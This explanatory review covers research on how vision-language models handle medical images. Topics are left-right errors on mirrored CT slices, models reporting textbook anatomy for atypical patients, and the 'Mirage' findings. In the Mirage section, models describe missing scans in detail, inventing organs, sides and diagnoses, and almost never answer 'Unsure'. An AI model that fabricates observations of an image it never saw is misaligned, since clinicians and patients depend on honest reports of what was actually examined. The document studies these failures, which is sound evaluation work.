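Wolf and colleagues argue that a flipped image does not show which side is the patient's left or right, so an anatomically correct answer must come from prior knowledge. This is true of the mirrored slices, but on an unmirrored slice, even a rotated one, a model could use the radiological convention instead.

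Wolf and colleagues told the models in the prompt to ignore anatomical correctness, which counts against this second explanation. They tried several versions of this instruction, and none measurably helped. But the version they published doesn't define "left" as the viewer's left, and the organ names still use the patient's sides. In "Is the left kidney to the left of the inferior vena cava?", the first "left" is the patient's and the second is the viewer's. Removing the organ names removes both this ambiguity and the reminder of textbook anatomy, so either or both could explain the jump to 85%.

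GPT-4o scored near 50% on the whole set and near 50% on the left-right questions, so it must also have scored near 50% on the above-below questions. Confusion between the patient's left and the viewer's left cannot explain the above-below score. GPT-4o might have read "below" as "nearer the feet", but that would be an odd reading of a question about the picture, since every structure on an axial slice is at the same height. It seems more likely that GPT-4o got little information about the organs' positions from the image. Ambiguity about sides may still have added to its errors on left and right.

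The reviewers at MICCAI, the medical imaging conference that published the work, raised related objections. One recommended rejection because no experiment separated poor spatial reasoning from failure to recognise the organs, and suggested asking questions such as "Is there a liver in this scan?" Wolf and colleagues replied that they had run such a test early on and that its results were consistent with their main findings, but they had left it out of the paper. This did not satisfy the reviewer, who also wanted evidence that errors on these questions lead to errors in diagnosis.

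Another reviewer wondered whether the models were failing only because the images were in unusual orientations. Wolf and colleagues answered that accuracy was also poor on the standard display. This answer is weaker than it seems, because on the standard display someone who uses the patient's frame, as radiologists do, will get every left-right question wrong when answers are scored by left and right in the picture.

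Scans of patients whose organs really are mirrored would be a better test, because their organs are on the opposite side of the body from where textbooks show them. A simpler test would be to ask which organ is nearer the left edge of the picture.

### Evidence from later models

The models in the original experiments date from 2024 and early 2025. *A Modular Agent for Reliable and Auditable Spatial Relation Verification* (Abel, Hillenhagen and colleagues, 2026) lists later results on the plain slices of 50.9% for Google's Gemma 3 and 50.3% for its medical variant, MedGemma. In the paper's own tests on 938 of the questions, MedGemma scored 51.8% and Qwen2-VL scored 51.6%. None of these small open models is recent. Nobody appears to have published MIRP results for GPT-5 or its successors, or for any Claude or Gemini model.

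Abel and colleagues also report F1 scores, which show that models can reach 50% in very different ways. Here

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of correct yes answers, FP the number of wrong yes answers and FN the number of wrong no answers. With equal numbers of yes and no questions, a model that always says yes has an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of 66.7%. MedGemma's F1 in their own run was 67.2%. Together with its accuracy, this means that it said yes to about 97% of the questions. GPT-4o had an F1 of 35.2% on the full set, which works out to a yes on only about a quarter of them. Reliance on anatomy alone would not produce such a strong preference for no, because textbook answers to randomly chosen questions should be yes about half the time. GPT-4o seems to have had a habit of saying no as well.

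There are reasons to expect newer models to do better. *What's left can't be right* (Hoehing, Rushe and Ventresque, 2023) reported left-right accuracy of 49% to 52% on ordinary photographs for CLIP and similar models, which score how well a caption fits a picture. Larger models did no better. The paper attributes these results partly to the training captions. In COCO, a widely used collection of captioned photographs, only about 1 caption in 500 contains "left" or "right", and some annotators write from the point of view of the person in the picture, which creates the same ambiguity that affects questions about a patient's organs.

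Models that generate answers now do much better on photographs. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* reports that Qwen and InternVL models answered 383 left-right questions with 72% to 93% accuracy. On medical images, GPT-5.5 did not swap sides when Chen and colleagues asked it to draw boxes. Newer models may also respond more to instructions about anatomy. Mayer and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers changed a lot when they told it in the prompt to expect atypical anatomy.

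The closest evidence for newer models on CT comes from SpatialMed, a benchmark built from 2,375 scans and presented in *Beyond Medical Diagnostics* (Trinh, Ding and colleagues, 2026). Its multiple-choice questions cover direction, extent, volume and size comparisons, and guessing would give 25%. GPT-5.4 averaged 39.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 43.1%. On the direction questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 51.8%, well below the 73.8% of LLaVA-Med, an older medical VLM. Models that could not process a whole scan received three slices through the centre of the structure in question, one in each plane.

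Trinh and colleagues tried to remove questions that a model could answer from general knowledge, rather than flipping images. They gave each question to three language models that could search medical literature but had no access to the scan, and discarded it if at least two answered correctly. This filter is sensible, but it keeps questions on which the textbook answer is wrong, so it may lower the scores of any model that depends on the same textbook knowledge. The results suggest that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash get some spatial information from CT images, though far too little to rely on.

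Processing the whole volume does not solve the problem either. *Lost in Volume* (Monon, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested eight medical VLMs that accept complete CT scans on 9,077 location questions written from radiology reports. Average accuracy was 34%.

### Checking answers against detected organs

TotalSegmentator had already located the organs in order to place the marks in MIRP. Once software has the coordinates of two organs, it can compare them without asking a VLM. Abel and colleagues, who include several of the researchers behind MIRP, built an agent that does this. An agent here is a program in which a language model hands parts of a task to other software. Theirs accepts a slice and an ordinary question, and answers in four steps:

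1. It turns the question into three parts, such as "liver", "left of" and "spleen". A simple parser tries first, and the VLM takes over if the wording is too complex.
2. It matches the two names to the 61 structures that its detector can recognise. If a name has no match, the agent returns an invalid result and records why.
3. The detector, a version of the object-detection network YOLO, draws boxes around the structures. The agent keeps the box with the highest confidence for each.
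4. A fixed rule compares the centres of the two boxes, horizontally for left and right and vertically for above and below.

The VLM processes the language but does not determine the positions. Abel and colleagues trained the detector on 421,023 outlined structures from MIRP and the two collections it draws on, and excluded every patient in the 938 test questions from the training data.

With Qwen2-VL as its language component, the agent answered 94.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 51.6% for Qwen2-VL alone. With MedGemma it reached 91.6%, compared with 51.8% for MedGemma alone. Both versions used the same detector, so the 2.5-point gap between them must come from how well each language model interpreted the questions.

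The comparison is a little unfair to the VLMs. Abel and colleagues used a shorter prompt that left out the original's instruction to ignore anatomical correctness, while the agent's rule has the viewer's frame built in. A model that answered in the patient's frame would lose marks for breaking a convention that wasn't in its prompt. This probably matters little, since the models in the original experiments had the instruction and still scored about 50%.

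The better version of the agent made 55 errors. In 28 of them, the detector found both organs but placed a box badly enough to reverse the order of the centres. In the kidney example, the two boxes would have to be off by more than 76 pixels in total for this to happen, but smaller errors are enough when the organs are closer together. Even a perfect box can lead to a wrong answer, because the correct answers use the organ's centre of mass and the agent uses the centre of the box. For a curved structure such as the colon, these two points can be far apart.

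Another 12 errors occurred because the detector missed an organ. Abel and colleagues report that the agent never gave an invalid output, so in these cases it apparently answered yes or no without locating both structures. Declining to answer would be safer in clinical use. The remaining 15 errors came from misinterpreting the question, for example by extracting the wrong organ or relation.

Abel and colleagues can sort the errors this way because the agent saves the result of each step. A radiologist can also check the boxes against the image, as with a segmentation outline. Someone has to do this check, because the last step applies its rule even when a box is badly placed.

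The detector probably also depends on anatomical priors. The structures it labels include the left and right kidneys, which look much alike on a single slice. On a randomly mirrored slice, the surrounding anatomy, such as the liver next to the right kidney, is the best clue for telling them apart. In a patient with mirrored organs, the detector could therefore swap the two labels, and the agent would base its answer on them. Segmenting the original volume avoids part of this problem because the volume's orientation data show which side is the patient's left.

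The same method could check sentences in a VLM-written report. The software would first have to convert left and right in the report, which are the patient's, to the viewer's left and right, which the agent's rule uses. It would also need a detector for tumours and other findings, because the current one recognises only anatomical structures. Even then, the current rule could check only which of two structures is further left or higher on a single slice, not whether a tumour touches a vessel or lies inside an organ.

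## Unusual anatomy reported as normal anatomy

Researchers can use scans of people with atypical anatomy to test whether a model reports what is in the image, without having to rotate or mirror it. Mayer and colleagues, mainly at the German Cancer Research Center, collected 100 images of atypical anatomy and matched each with an image of typical anatomy. They released the benchmark, AdversarialAnatomyBench, in December 2025 and last revised it in November 2026.

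### Horseshoe kidneys, mirrored organs and extra fingers

In a horseshoe kidney, a bridge of tissue in front of the spine joins the two kidneys, usually at their lower ends. It joins the upper ends in fewer than 10% of cases, according to *Nephron-Sparing Strategies for Tumor-Bearing Horseshoe Kidney*. *Rare and Unusual Consequences of Blunt Abdominal Trauma* puts the frequency of horseshoe kidney at about 1 in 400, close to the commonly cited 1 in 500, and adds that the joined kidneys often sit lower than normal. An axial slice above the bridge shows two kidneys that look separate, so a reader needs a slice that includes the bridge to recognise the variant.

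*Incidental Detection of Situs Inversus Totalis During Preoperative Evaluation for Thyroid Cancer* notes that in situs inversus, the mirror-image arrangement of the organs, the tip of the heart points to the patient's right and appendicitis may cause pain on the left. The usual prevalence estimate of 1 in 10,000 may be too low. *Gastric cancer in a situs inversus totalis patient* cites three Japanese series of chest radiographs with 28 cases among 107,360 patients, or about 1 in 3,800, and gives 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 8,000 as a plausible overall range.

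Extra fingers or toes (polydactyly) occur in 0.37 to 1.2 of every 1,000 births, according to *A review of polydactyly and its inheritance* (Bubshait, 2022). The benchmark also includes extra teeth, a double ureter, a thirteenth pair of ribs and a triplet pregnancy.

### Asking the same question about both images

Mayer and colleagues wrote 34 questions whose answer is a number or a category, such as how many fingers a hand has or whether the liver touches the spleen. They asked each question about atypical and typical images, with a neutral prompt. The images are radiographs, photographs, CT, MRI and ultrasound images, magnetic resonance angiograms (MRI of blood vessels) and fluoroscopy images (from live X-ray video). Most of the models accept only flat images, so the researchers used single slices of CT and MRI scans and chose them with a medical student to make sure one slice was enough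 to answer the question.

The 25 models, four of them medical VLMs, averaged 71% on typical anatomy and 28% on atypical anatomy, or about 50% overall. A program that ignored the image and always gave the textbook answer would also average about 50%, with about 100% on typical anatomy and about 0% on atypical anatomy.

GPT-5 was the most accurate model on atypical images, answering 43.9% of questions correctly, compared with 79.9% on typical ones. Three medical students with little radiology experience answered the same questions and averaged 83.0% on atypical images and 91.2% on typical ones. The students' accuracy was therefore about 8 percentage points lower on atypical images, while GPT-5's was 36 points lower.

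### How many errors match the textbook

A model that is wrong about an atypical image may have relied on its anatomical prior or simply miscounted. To tell these apart, Mayer and colleagues report a bias rate, the percentage of atypical images for which the model gives the typical answer. If a hand has six fingers, the answer "five" adds to the bias rate, while "seven" is an error that does not. Adults normally have 28 to 32 teeth, so any number in that range counts as the typical answer.

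GPT-5 was wrong on 56.1% of atypical images (100 − 43.9) and had a bias rate of 49.1%, so 87.5% of its errors (49.1 / 56.1) matched the textbook. The table gives the same calculation for two other models. All three used a medium reasoning setting.

| Model | Correct on typical images | Correct on atypical images | Bias rate | Share of errors that match the textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% | 49.1% | 88% |
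| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% | 83% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.1% | 26.0% | 69.0% | 93% |

The three models are almost equally accurate on typical anatomy, so a test with only typical images would not have shown Claude 4.5 Sonnet's much lower accuracy on atypical ones.

The students were wrong on 17.0% of atypical images. Even if they had given the textbook answer every time they were wrong, their bias rate would have been about a third of GPT-5's.

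The last column somewhat overstates the role of priors, because some questions have only one possible wrong answer. If a model is wrong about whether the liver touches the spleen, it has necessarily given the typical answer, even if it was guessing. Counting questions don't have this problem, and they make up 61 of the 100 pairs.

These rates also show how little a textbook answer from a model says about the patient. Suppose that a variant occurs in 1 person in 500 and that GPT-5's average rates apply to it. GPT-5 gives the typical answer for 79.9% of people without the variant and 49.1% of people with it. After a typical answer, the chance that the patient has the variant is

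(0.002 × 0.491) / (0.002 × 0.491 + 0.998 × 0.799) ≈ 0.0012

or about 1 in 810. The answer is very likely to be correct, but mainly because the variant was rare to begin with. After the same answer from one of the students, the chance would be at most about 1 in 2,700.

### The same error on everyday pictures

The bias rate comes from *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025), which used familiar images with one detail changed, such as a dog with five legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, answered every question about the unmodified images correctly. On the altered images, they averaged 17% accuracy, and 76% of their answers matched common knowledge. The problem is therefore not specific to medicine, so a lack of medical training cannot fully explain it.

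Nobody appears to have published results on AdversarialAnatomyBench for GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4. The benchmark's November 2026 revision still covers the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 generation. The closest evidence for somewhat newer models is *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), which asked 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, to count the parts of animals and objects in 554 pairs of ordinary and altered images. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary images to 49.5% on the altered ones, where the models gave the usual count in 77% of their errors. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, although they saw each image for only a few seconds.

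Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary images, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. Google's open model Gemma 4 31B did best on the altered images, at 64.6%. Alzahrani and colleagues switched off reasoning for this comparison, so the models might have done a little better at their usual settings.

In their tests, models gave the usual count for about two thirds of the images with a part removed, but for only 22% to 36% of those with parts added. If the same holds for scans, models would overlook a missing kidney more often than an extra finger.

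### Larger models and different prompts

Mayer and colleagues tried many ways of closing the gap between typical and atypical images, and none succeeded. They compared five Qwen3-VL models with 2 billion to 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and the gap remained at every size. But these models are an imperfect test of scale, because the two largest use only some of their parameters for each token. The 30-billion-parameter model uses about 3 billion, fewer than the 8-billion-parameter model.

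Model size seems to help somewhat on everyday pictures. Alzahrani and colleagues found that larger models did better on altered images in most of the open model families they tested, though larger Gemma 3 models did worse. Even the best model they tested was far less accurate on altered images than on ordinary ones.

Warnings in the prompt also helped a little. One prompt told the model that the image might show rare cases or non-standard anatomy, and another told it to ignore population biases. Across eight models, most gains on atypical images were between 4 and 14 points. A gain of 14 points would bring GPT-5 to 58%, still well below its 80% on typical images. Alzahrani and colleagues found a similar average gain of 4.3 points when they warned models that some images were digitally altered. The same warning made almost no difference to people, who were already counting what they saw.

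Mayer and colleagues tried nine more prompts on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Some told the models to describe the image before answering, to reconsider their first answer, or to reason in German in case the prior was tied to English. The researchers also showed the models two solved examples of the same question, one typical and one atypical. The gap remained in every case.

Only one prompt had a large effect, and it cannot be used in practice. It said that the image probably showed atypical anatomy, gave the atypical answer, and told the model to answer differently only if it had direct visual evidence:

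| Model | Atypical images, neutral prompt | Atypical images, prompt with atypical answer | Typical images, neutral prompt | Typical images, prompt with atypical answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44% | 95% | 80% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 82% | 81% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41% | 50% | 67% | 57% |

For atypical images, the answer in the prompt was the correct one, so GPT-5 could score 95% by repeating it. Its accuracy on typical images is more informative, and fell by almost half when the prompt suggested a wrong answer. Mayer and colleagues conclude that the suggestion in the prompt largely determines what the models answer. This is a little too strong, because the prompt also told the models to favour the suggested answer, and GPT-5 still answered correctly on 42% of typical images. But the result raises the concern that a mistaken note in a patient's referral could change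 what a model reports about the scan.

### Longer reasoning and the image representation

More reasoning made no clear difference on atypical images. GPT-5 scored 42.9% at its low reasoning setting, 43.9% at medium and 43.0% at high. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet also varied by no more than 4 points, with no upward trend. Sivri and colleagues had found that thinking mode raised ChatGPT-5 Plus's score by 17 points when it named numbered structures. Those structures were in their usual positions, so a model could work out their names from its knowledge of typical anatomy, but relying on that knowledge leads to the wrong answer on an atypical image.

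Mayer and colleagues suggest that reasoning fails because it cannot recover information that the model never extracted from the image. To investigate this, they compared the image vectors that two open models produced for typical and atypical images. For nine of the ten most common questions, the closest typical and atypical images had more similar vectors than two typical images usually did. They take this as preliminary evidence that the vision encoder separates unusual anatomy poorly from typical anatomy.

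This evidence is weak because it compares a minimum with a median. For the question about fingers and toes, the minimum is the distance between the closest of 196 mixed pairs, and the median is taken over 91 typical pairs. The minimum will usually be lower even if atypical images are, on the whole, clearly different from typical ones. Mayer and colleagues also averaged all the patches of an image into one vector, which they acknowledge could hide an extra finger.

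Evidence from everyday pictures suggests that some of the visual information does reach the model. Alzahrani and colleagues found signs of the correct count inside open models that gave the usual count as their answer. When the models made this error, they attended less to the parts being counted. Replacing the animal's name in the question with a word such as "animal" changed almost nothing, so the models seem to identify the animal from the picture and then give its usual number of legs. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, and removing the background raised it by 21 points in earlier experiments by Vo and colleagues.

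### Drawing boxes and answering "unsure"

For the counting questions, Mayer and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL 235B to draw a box around every relevant structure, such as a finger or kidney, and then counted the boxes. Gemini drew the correct number of boxes on 83.7% of typical images but only 9.9% of atypical ones. On 73.6% of atypical images, it drew the textbook number. These questions have many possible wrong answers, yet the textbook number made up 82% of Gemini's errors on atypical images (73.6 / 90.1) and 60% of Qwen3-VL's.

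Gemini apparently drew five boxes on many hands that did not have five fingers. Mayer and colleagues think this makes it less likely that the error arises only when the model puts its answer into words. But the model also writes the box coordinates as text, so a bias toward five fingers could affect them in the same way it could affect a number in a sentence.

Showing the model where to look may help more. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, added boxes, crops and enlarged views to altered images. Some of these images were brain MRI scans in which they had replaced the tumour region with the same region from another type of MRI image. Without this help, GPT-5's average accuracy over all five subject areas was 78.3% on the original images and 46.7% on the altered ones. Crops and enlarged views improved the results of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but did little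 for several open models or made their results worse. Someone in a hospital would have to know which part of the scan is unusual before they could supply such a view.

Mayer and colleagues also told the models that they could answer "Unsure". Although most of the models' answers on atypical images were wrong, they chose "Unsure" for only about 2.5% of these images on average, and none did so for more than 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick never used the option.

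### Training on unusual examples

Another approach is to train models on more unusual cases. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) describes training on simple computer drawings of birds and four-legged animals, with the number of legs varied. Two small Qwen models had scored 0% on Vo and colleagues' altered animals. After training, they scored between 22% and 35%, depending on the model and training method. They improved less, and less consistently, on altered logos, flags and other subjects.

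If training on anatomy works the same way, training a model on images of six-fingered hands would not teach it to recognise a horseshoe kidney, and developers would need examples of each variant. Mayer and colleagues recommend collecting more real images of rare anatomy, because there may be too few at present to produce realistic synthetic ones.

### Questions that invite an unusual answer

When Mayer and colleagues asked whether an image showed anything atypical, most models flagged the majority of both typical and atypical images, but their explanations rarely named the variant. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, and it named the right variant in only 34.1% of the atypical images it flagged. Some of the other findings the models reported may have been real, because an image with typical kidneys can still show disease elsewhere.

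The researchers also wrote questions about clinical decisions for 70 of the images, half of them atypical. One question asked whether one newborn resuscitation team was enough for a premature delivery, which depends on whether the ultrasound shows one baby or several. Unlike on the main benchmark, the models did better on atypical images than on typical ones. GPT-5 answered correctly on 88.6% of atypical images and 22.9% of typical ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.0% and 42.9%.

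The models tended to choose the more cautious option, which was correct for atypical anatomy and wrong for typical anatomy. They had not become better at recognising variants. Always choosing the cautious option would have scored 50% overall, compared with 56% for GPT-5 and 61% for Gemini. Mayer and colleagues treat this test as preliminary because the results depend heavily on the wording of the questions. The results do suggest that wording can push a model toward either error. For example, a model that reports a normal pregnancy when asked to count the babies may call for a second team when asked about the delivery.

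### How well the benchmark represents patients

With 100 atypical images, the overall gap is too large to be due to chance. GPT-5's accuracy on them has a 95% confidence interval of 38% to 50%, and the gap remained when Mayer and colleagues repeated the test five times. It also remained when they lowered the resolution and contrast of all the images, so a difference in image quality is unlikely to explain it.

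Results for single variants are much less certain. GPT-5 got no atypical image right for 16 of the 34 questions, but 15 of the questions have only one atypical image. Only four concern the side of the heart, and unless a side marker is visible, these also require assuming that nobody mirrored the image.

Mayer and colleagues chose variants that contradict what people expect of a body, so 28% is not an estimate of accuracy on unusual patients in general. Many of the images came from public teaching collections, which tend to publish clear examples, so routine scans may be harder for both models and students. Some models may also have been trained on these images with captions that named the variant, in which case their accuracy on new patients could be even lower.

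An ordinary accuracy test would barely detect the problem. If GPT-5's average rates applied to a variant found in 1 in 500 people, its accuracy on consecutive patients would be 0.998 × 79.9 + 0.002 × 43.9 = 79.8%, compared with 79.9% on typical patients alone, even though a patient with the variant would be almost three times as likely to get a wrong answer. Among 100,000 patients, it would give wrong answers for about 112 of the 200 with the variant and about 20,000 of the others.

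Taken together, though, variants are common. In *Exploring Anatomical Variations of Abdominal Arteries Through Computed Tomography*, Jalamneh, Nassar and colleagues (2023) examined 550 CT scans made to show blood vessels and found unusual liver arteries in about 35% of patients and extra kidney arteries in about 31%. By their counts, 306 patients (56%) had at least one of the two. These arteries are small, and many readers would expect a fixed pattern less firmly than they expect five fingers, so the bias rates from AdversarialAnatomyBench may not apply to them.

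### Testing models on consecutive patients

To show the same failure in routine practice, researchers would need scans from consecutive patients and a reliable record of each patient's anatomy. The model would write ordinary reports, without any question that hints at the variant. The researchers would then count how often it described an atypical structure as normal, and separately count the reports that didn't mention the structure.

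A model's reports would have to be compared with radiologists' reports on the same scans, because radiologists also leave variants out. *Vascular and Urinary Tract Anatomic Variants Relevant to Para-Aortic Lymphadenectomy* (Kovačević, Hočevar and colleagues, 2023) reports on 58 consecutive women who had lymph nodes near the aorta removed because of cancer. The surgeons found variants of the blood vessels or urinary tract in 11 of the women, but the radiologists' CT reports had mentioned a variant in only two. The radiologists may have noticed some of the others and thought them unimportant, and the scans were not designed to show the urinary tract in detail. Still, a model that failed to mention nine of these 11 variants would have done no worse than the radiologists. The students' 83.0% is too high a standard for an ordinary report, because the students were asked directly about the relevant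 structure.

Surgical findings can also be an incomplete record of anatomy. Kovačević and colleagues found extra kidney arteries in 4 of 58 patients, or 7%, far below the 31% that Jalamneh and colleagues found when two radiologists specifically looked for variants. The patients differed, but the surgeons probably also missed some arteries. A dedicated reading of high-quality CT scans would be a better reference for blood vessels.

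Starting with common variants would be most practical. At the frequencies above, finding 100 patients with extra kidney arteries would take about 320 scans, compared with about 50,000 for 100 horseshoe kidneys and 400,000 to 800,000 for 100 cases of situs inversus. For the rarest variants, researchers would have to search hospital archives for known cases and mix them with ordinary scans.

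## Describing scans that were never supplied

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026), a study mainly by researchers at Stanford University, tested what models do when they are given no image. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 often described the missing image in detail, and they could answer many benchmark questions correctly without it.

### Questions with no image attached

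The researchers wrote 200 questions that refer to an image, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them to the models without any images. The questions cover 20 categories, from radiographs and tissue slides to number plates and paintings. GPT-5 judged the answers, counting each one as a "mirage" unless the model had mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. On average, the models gave mirage answers more than 60% of the time.

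When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to look for a stroke on a brain MRI without giving it one, it described a large bright area in the left half of the brain and named the artery that supplies it. Asked to identify the tissue in a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and both cited microscopic features. These answers read just like descriptions of real images, so a person who saw only the text could not tell that the model had invented the side or the organ.

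The rate of mirage answers depends heavily on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, most of them gave mirage answers 90% to 100% of the time, perhaps because the instruction implies that there is an image. The companies' consumer apps detected the missing image more often than the same models did through the programming interface, but the difference disappeared when the prompt mentioned an attachment.

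Other tests have found much lower rates. When OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a benchmark about charts, GPT-5 answered confidently about the missing charts 9% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the older o3 model (*Introducing GPT-5*). In a test by Carnegie Mellon student Siddharth Vohra, Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini invented a diagnosis in 18% of cases (Sapio, 2026, *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*). The scoring in *Mirage* may also raise its rate somewhat, because a general answer that described no image would count as a mirage if it expressed no doubt.

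### Invented findings and disease

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing image, including a chest radiograph and a brain MRI, 200 times each. "Normal" was among the most common answers, and the model often gave no diagnosis. But overall it named diseases more often, including heart attacks, melanoma and other cancers that would need urgent attention.

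With anatomy, models tend to make the opposite error and report what is typical. This may be because people who ask for a diagnosis usually have something wrong with them, whereas nearly every description of a hand mentions five fingers. The prompt's statement that one image was attached and its request for a "final diagnosis" may also have contributed.

### Unsuitable images

Ordinary software can easily detect a missing image by checking whether a file is attached, but an image that is present and useless is harder to catch. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) describes adding noise or blur until the images no longer supported reliable answers. MedGemma then still answered about 85% of the radiology questions it had originally got right, instead of abstaining. On photographs of the retina, it answered 65% with noise but only 16% with blur.

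Further training can make models abstain more often. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), ten models answered 45% to 88% of questions with a blank or wrong image before training, and 3% to 18% after. The trained models no longer answered when the image was blank, and their remaining failures were on wrong images from the same field as the right one. These failures are a serious problem for hospitals, where a wrong image is likely to be another patient's scan of the same type. The trained models also declined to answer some questions about valid images.

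### Accuracy with and without images

To measure how well models can do on existing benchmarks without the images, Asadi and colleagues calculated a "mirage score":

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

GPT-5.1 correctly answered 456 of the 1,042 questions (43.8%) in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, without the images. With the images, it answered 61.5% correctly. Its mirage score, which is its accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them, is therefore 71%. Across four models and six benchmarks, the average scores were 70% to 80%, and scores tended to be highest on medical benchmarks.

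The paper's counts allow the same calculation for three models on MicroVQA and on MedXpertQA-MM, which tests general medical knowledge:

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy without images | Accuracy with images | Mirage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | MicroVQA | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% |
| GPT-5.1 | MedXpertQA-MM | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MicroVQA | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% |
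| Gemini 3 Pro | MicroVQA | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% |

Asadi and colleagues write that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. The results for Gemini 3 Pro contradict this, since adding images raised its accuracy by 36.7 points on MicroVQA and 39.9 points on MedXpertQA-MM.

The mirage score also includes lucky guesses. With five options per question, random guessing gives 20%, so a model that learned nothing from the text but scored 61.5% with images would still have a mirage score of 33%. Subtracting 20 points from both of GPT-5.1's MicroVQA accuracies lowers its score from 71% to 57%. Guessing raises the score more on VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark, because the researchers used only yes-or-no questions. A model that was right 80% of the time with images and guessed at random without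 them would have a mirage score of 63%.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

A model that cannot process images can answer questions about chest radiographs too accurately for guessing to explain. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a multiple-choice benchmark. On test questions kept out of its training, it beat all the leading vision-language models in the comparison and outscored the radiologists by more than 10% on average.

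The original Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test. It probably learned patterns in the text, such as which kinds of answer tend to be correct for which kinds of question. The result shows that a model can get a top score on ReXVQA without any radiographs. It is not evidence that a language model knows more about radiographs than the radiologists do, because they had no training in those patterns.

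Benchmark designers often try to remove questions that a model can answer from the text alone by telling the model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that this instruction lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university subjects, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in five. They suggest that models work differently when they behave as if an image were present, though they did not test the mechanism. The instruction may simply have made GPT-5.1 more cautious. Either way, a filter based on guessing will miss some of the questions it is meant to remove.

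### Why image-free accuracy is not a test of image use

A model's high accuracy without images shows that the questions can be answered without them, but not that the model ignores images when it has them. A radiologist asked which side a patient's liver is on, without seeing a scan, will answer "the right" and almost always be correct. That doesn't mean the radiologist would ignore a scan showing the liver on the left.

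Asadi and colleagues accept this limit and say they do not claim that models never use images. Some of their results suggest that models do. They shortened three benchmarks by removing every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without the image. With images, GPT-5.1 scored 67.1% on the remaining MMMU-Pro questions. It had got all of these wrong without images, and guessing again would not produce such a high score.

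On the shortened MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% with images, below the 20% expected from guessing. The images apparently helped it little on these questions, although these questions may also be the hardest in the benchmark. The shortening removed 77% of MicroVQA, but this overstates how many questions the models could answer from the text, because if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³).

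Comparing a model's answers to the same question with and without the image also does not show whether the model used the image. If both answers are "right kidney", the model may have guessed without the image and recognised the kidney with it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) acknowledges that the output alone cannot show this, and treats the comparison only as a proxy.

### Swapping one patient's radiograph for another's

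A better test is to change the image so that the correct answer changes while the question stays the same. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, first published June 2026) reports a test of this kind with 2,548 yes-or-no questions. Most asked whether a finding such as pneumonia was present, and the rest asked whether a sentence from a report fitted the radiograph.

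For the questions about findings, the researchers swapped each radiograph twice, first for one from a patient with the same correct answer and then for one from a patient with the opposite answer. After each swap, they counted how many of a model's originally correct answers changed. A model that read the radiographs perfectly would change none of these answers after the first swap and all of them after the second. A model that ignored the radiographs would change none after either swap, and one that answered at random would change about the same number after each.

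| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Correct answers that changed when the correct answer stayed the same | Correct answers that changed when the correct answer was reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| MedGemma 27B, without images | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
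| Mistral Small 4 119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |

Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL and the smaller MedGemma clearly used the radiographs, because their answers changed much more often when swapping the radiograph changed the correct answer than when it didn't. LLaVA-Med received every radiograph and answered yes each time. Mistral Small 4 changed some answers after a swap, but about as often whether or not the correct answer had changed.

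The larger MedGemma received only the questions and was still more accurate than LLaVA-Med and Mistral Small 4. It answered yes to 92.6% of the questions about findings, so it did well wherever findings were common. It scored 91.8% on 452 questions where the finding was always present, beating Gemma 4. It scored 46.4% on another 1,400 questions, where the correct answer was no slightly more than half the time.

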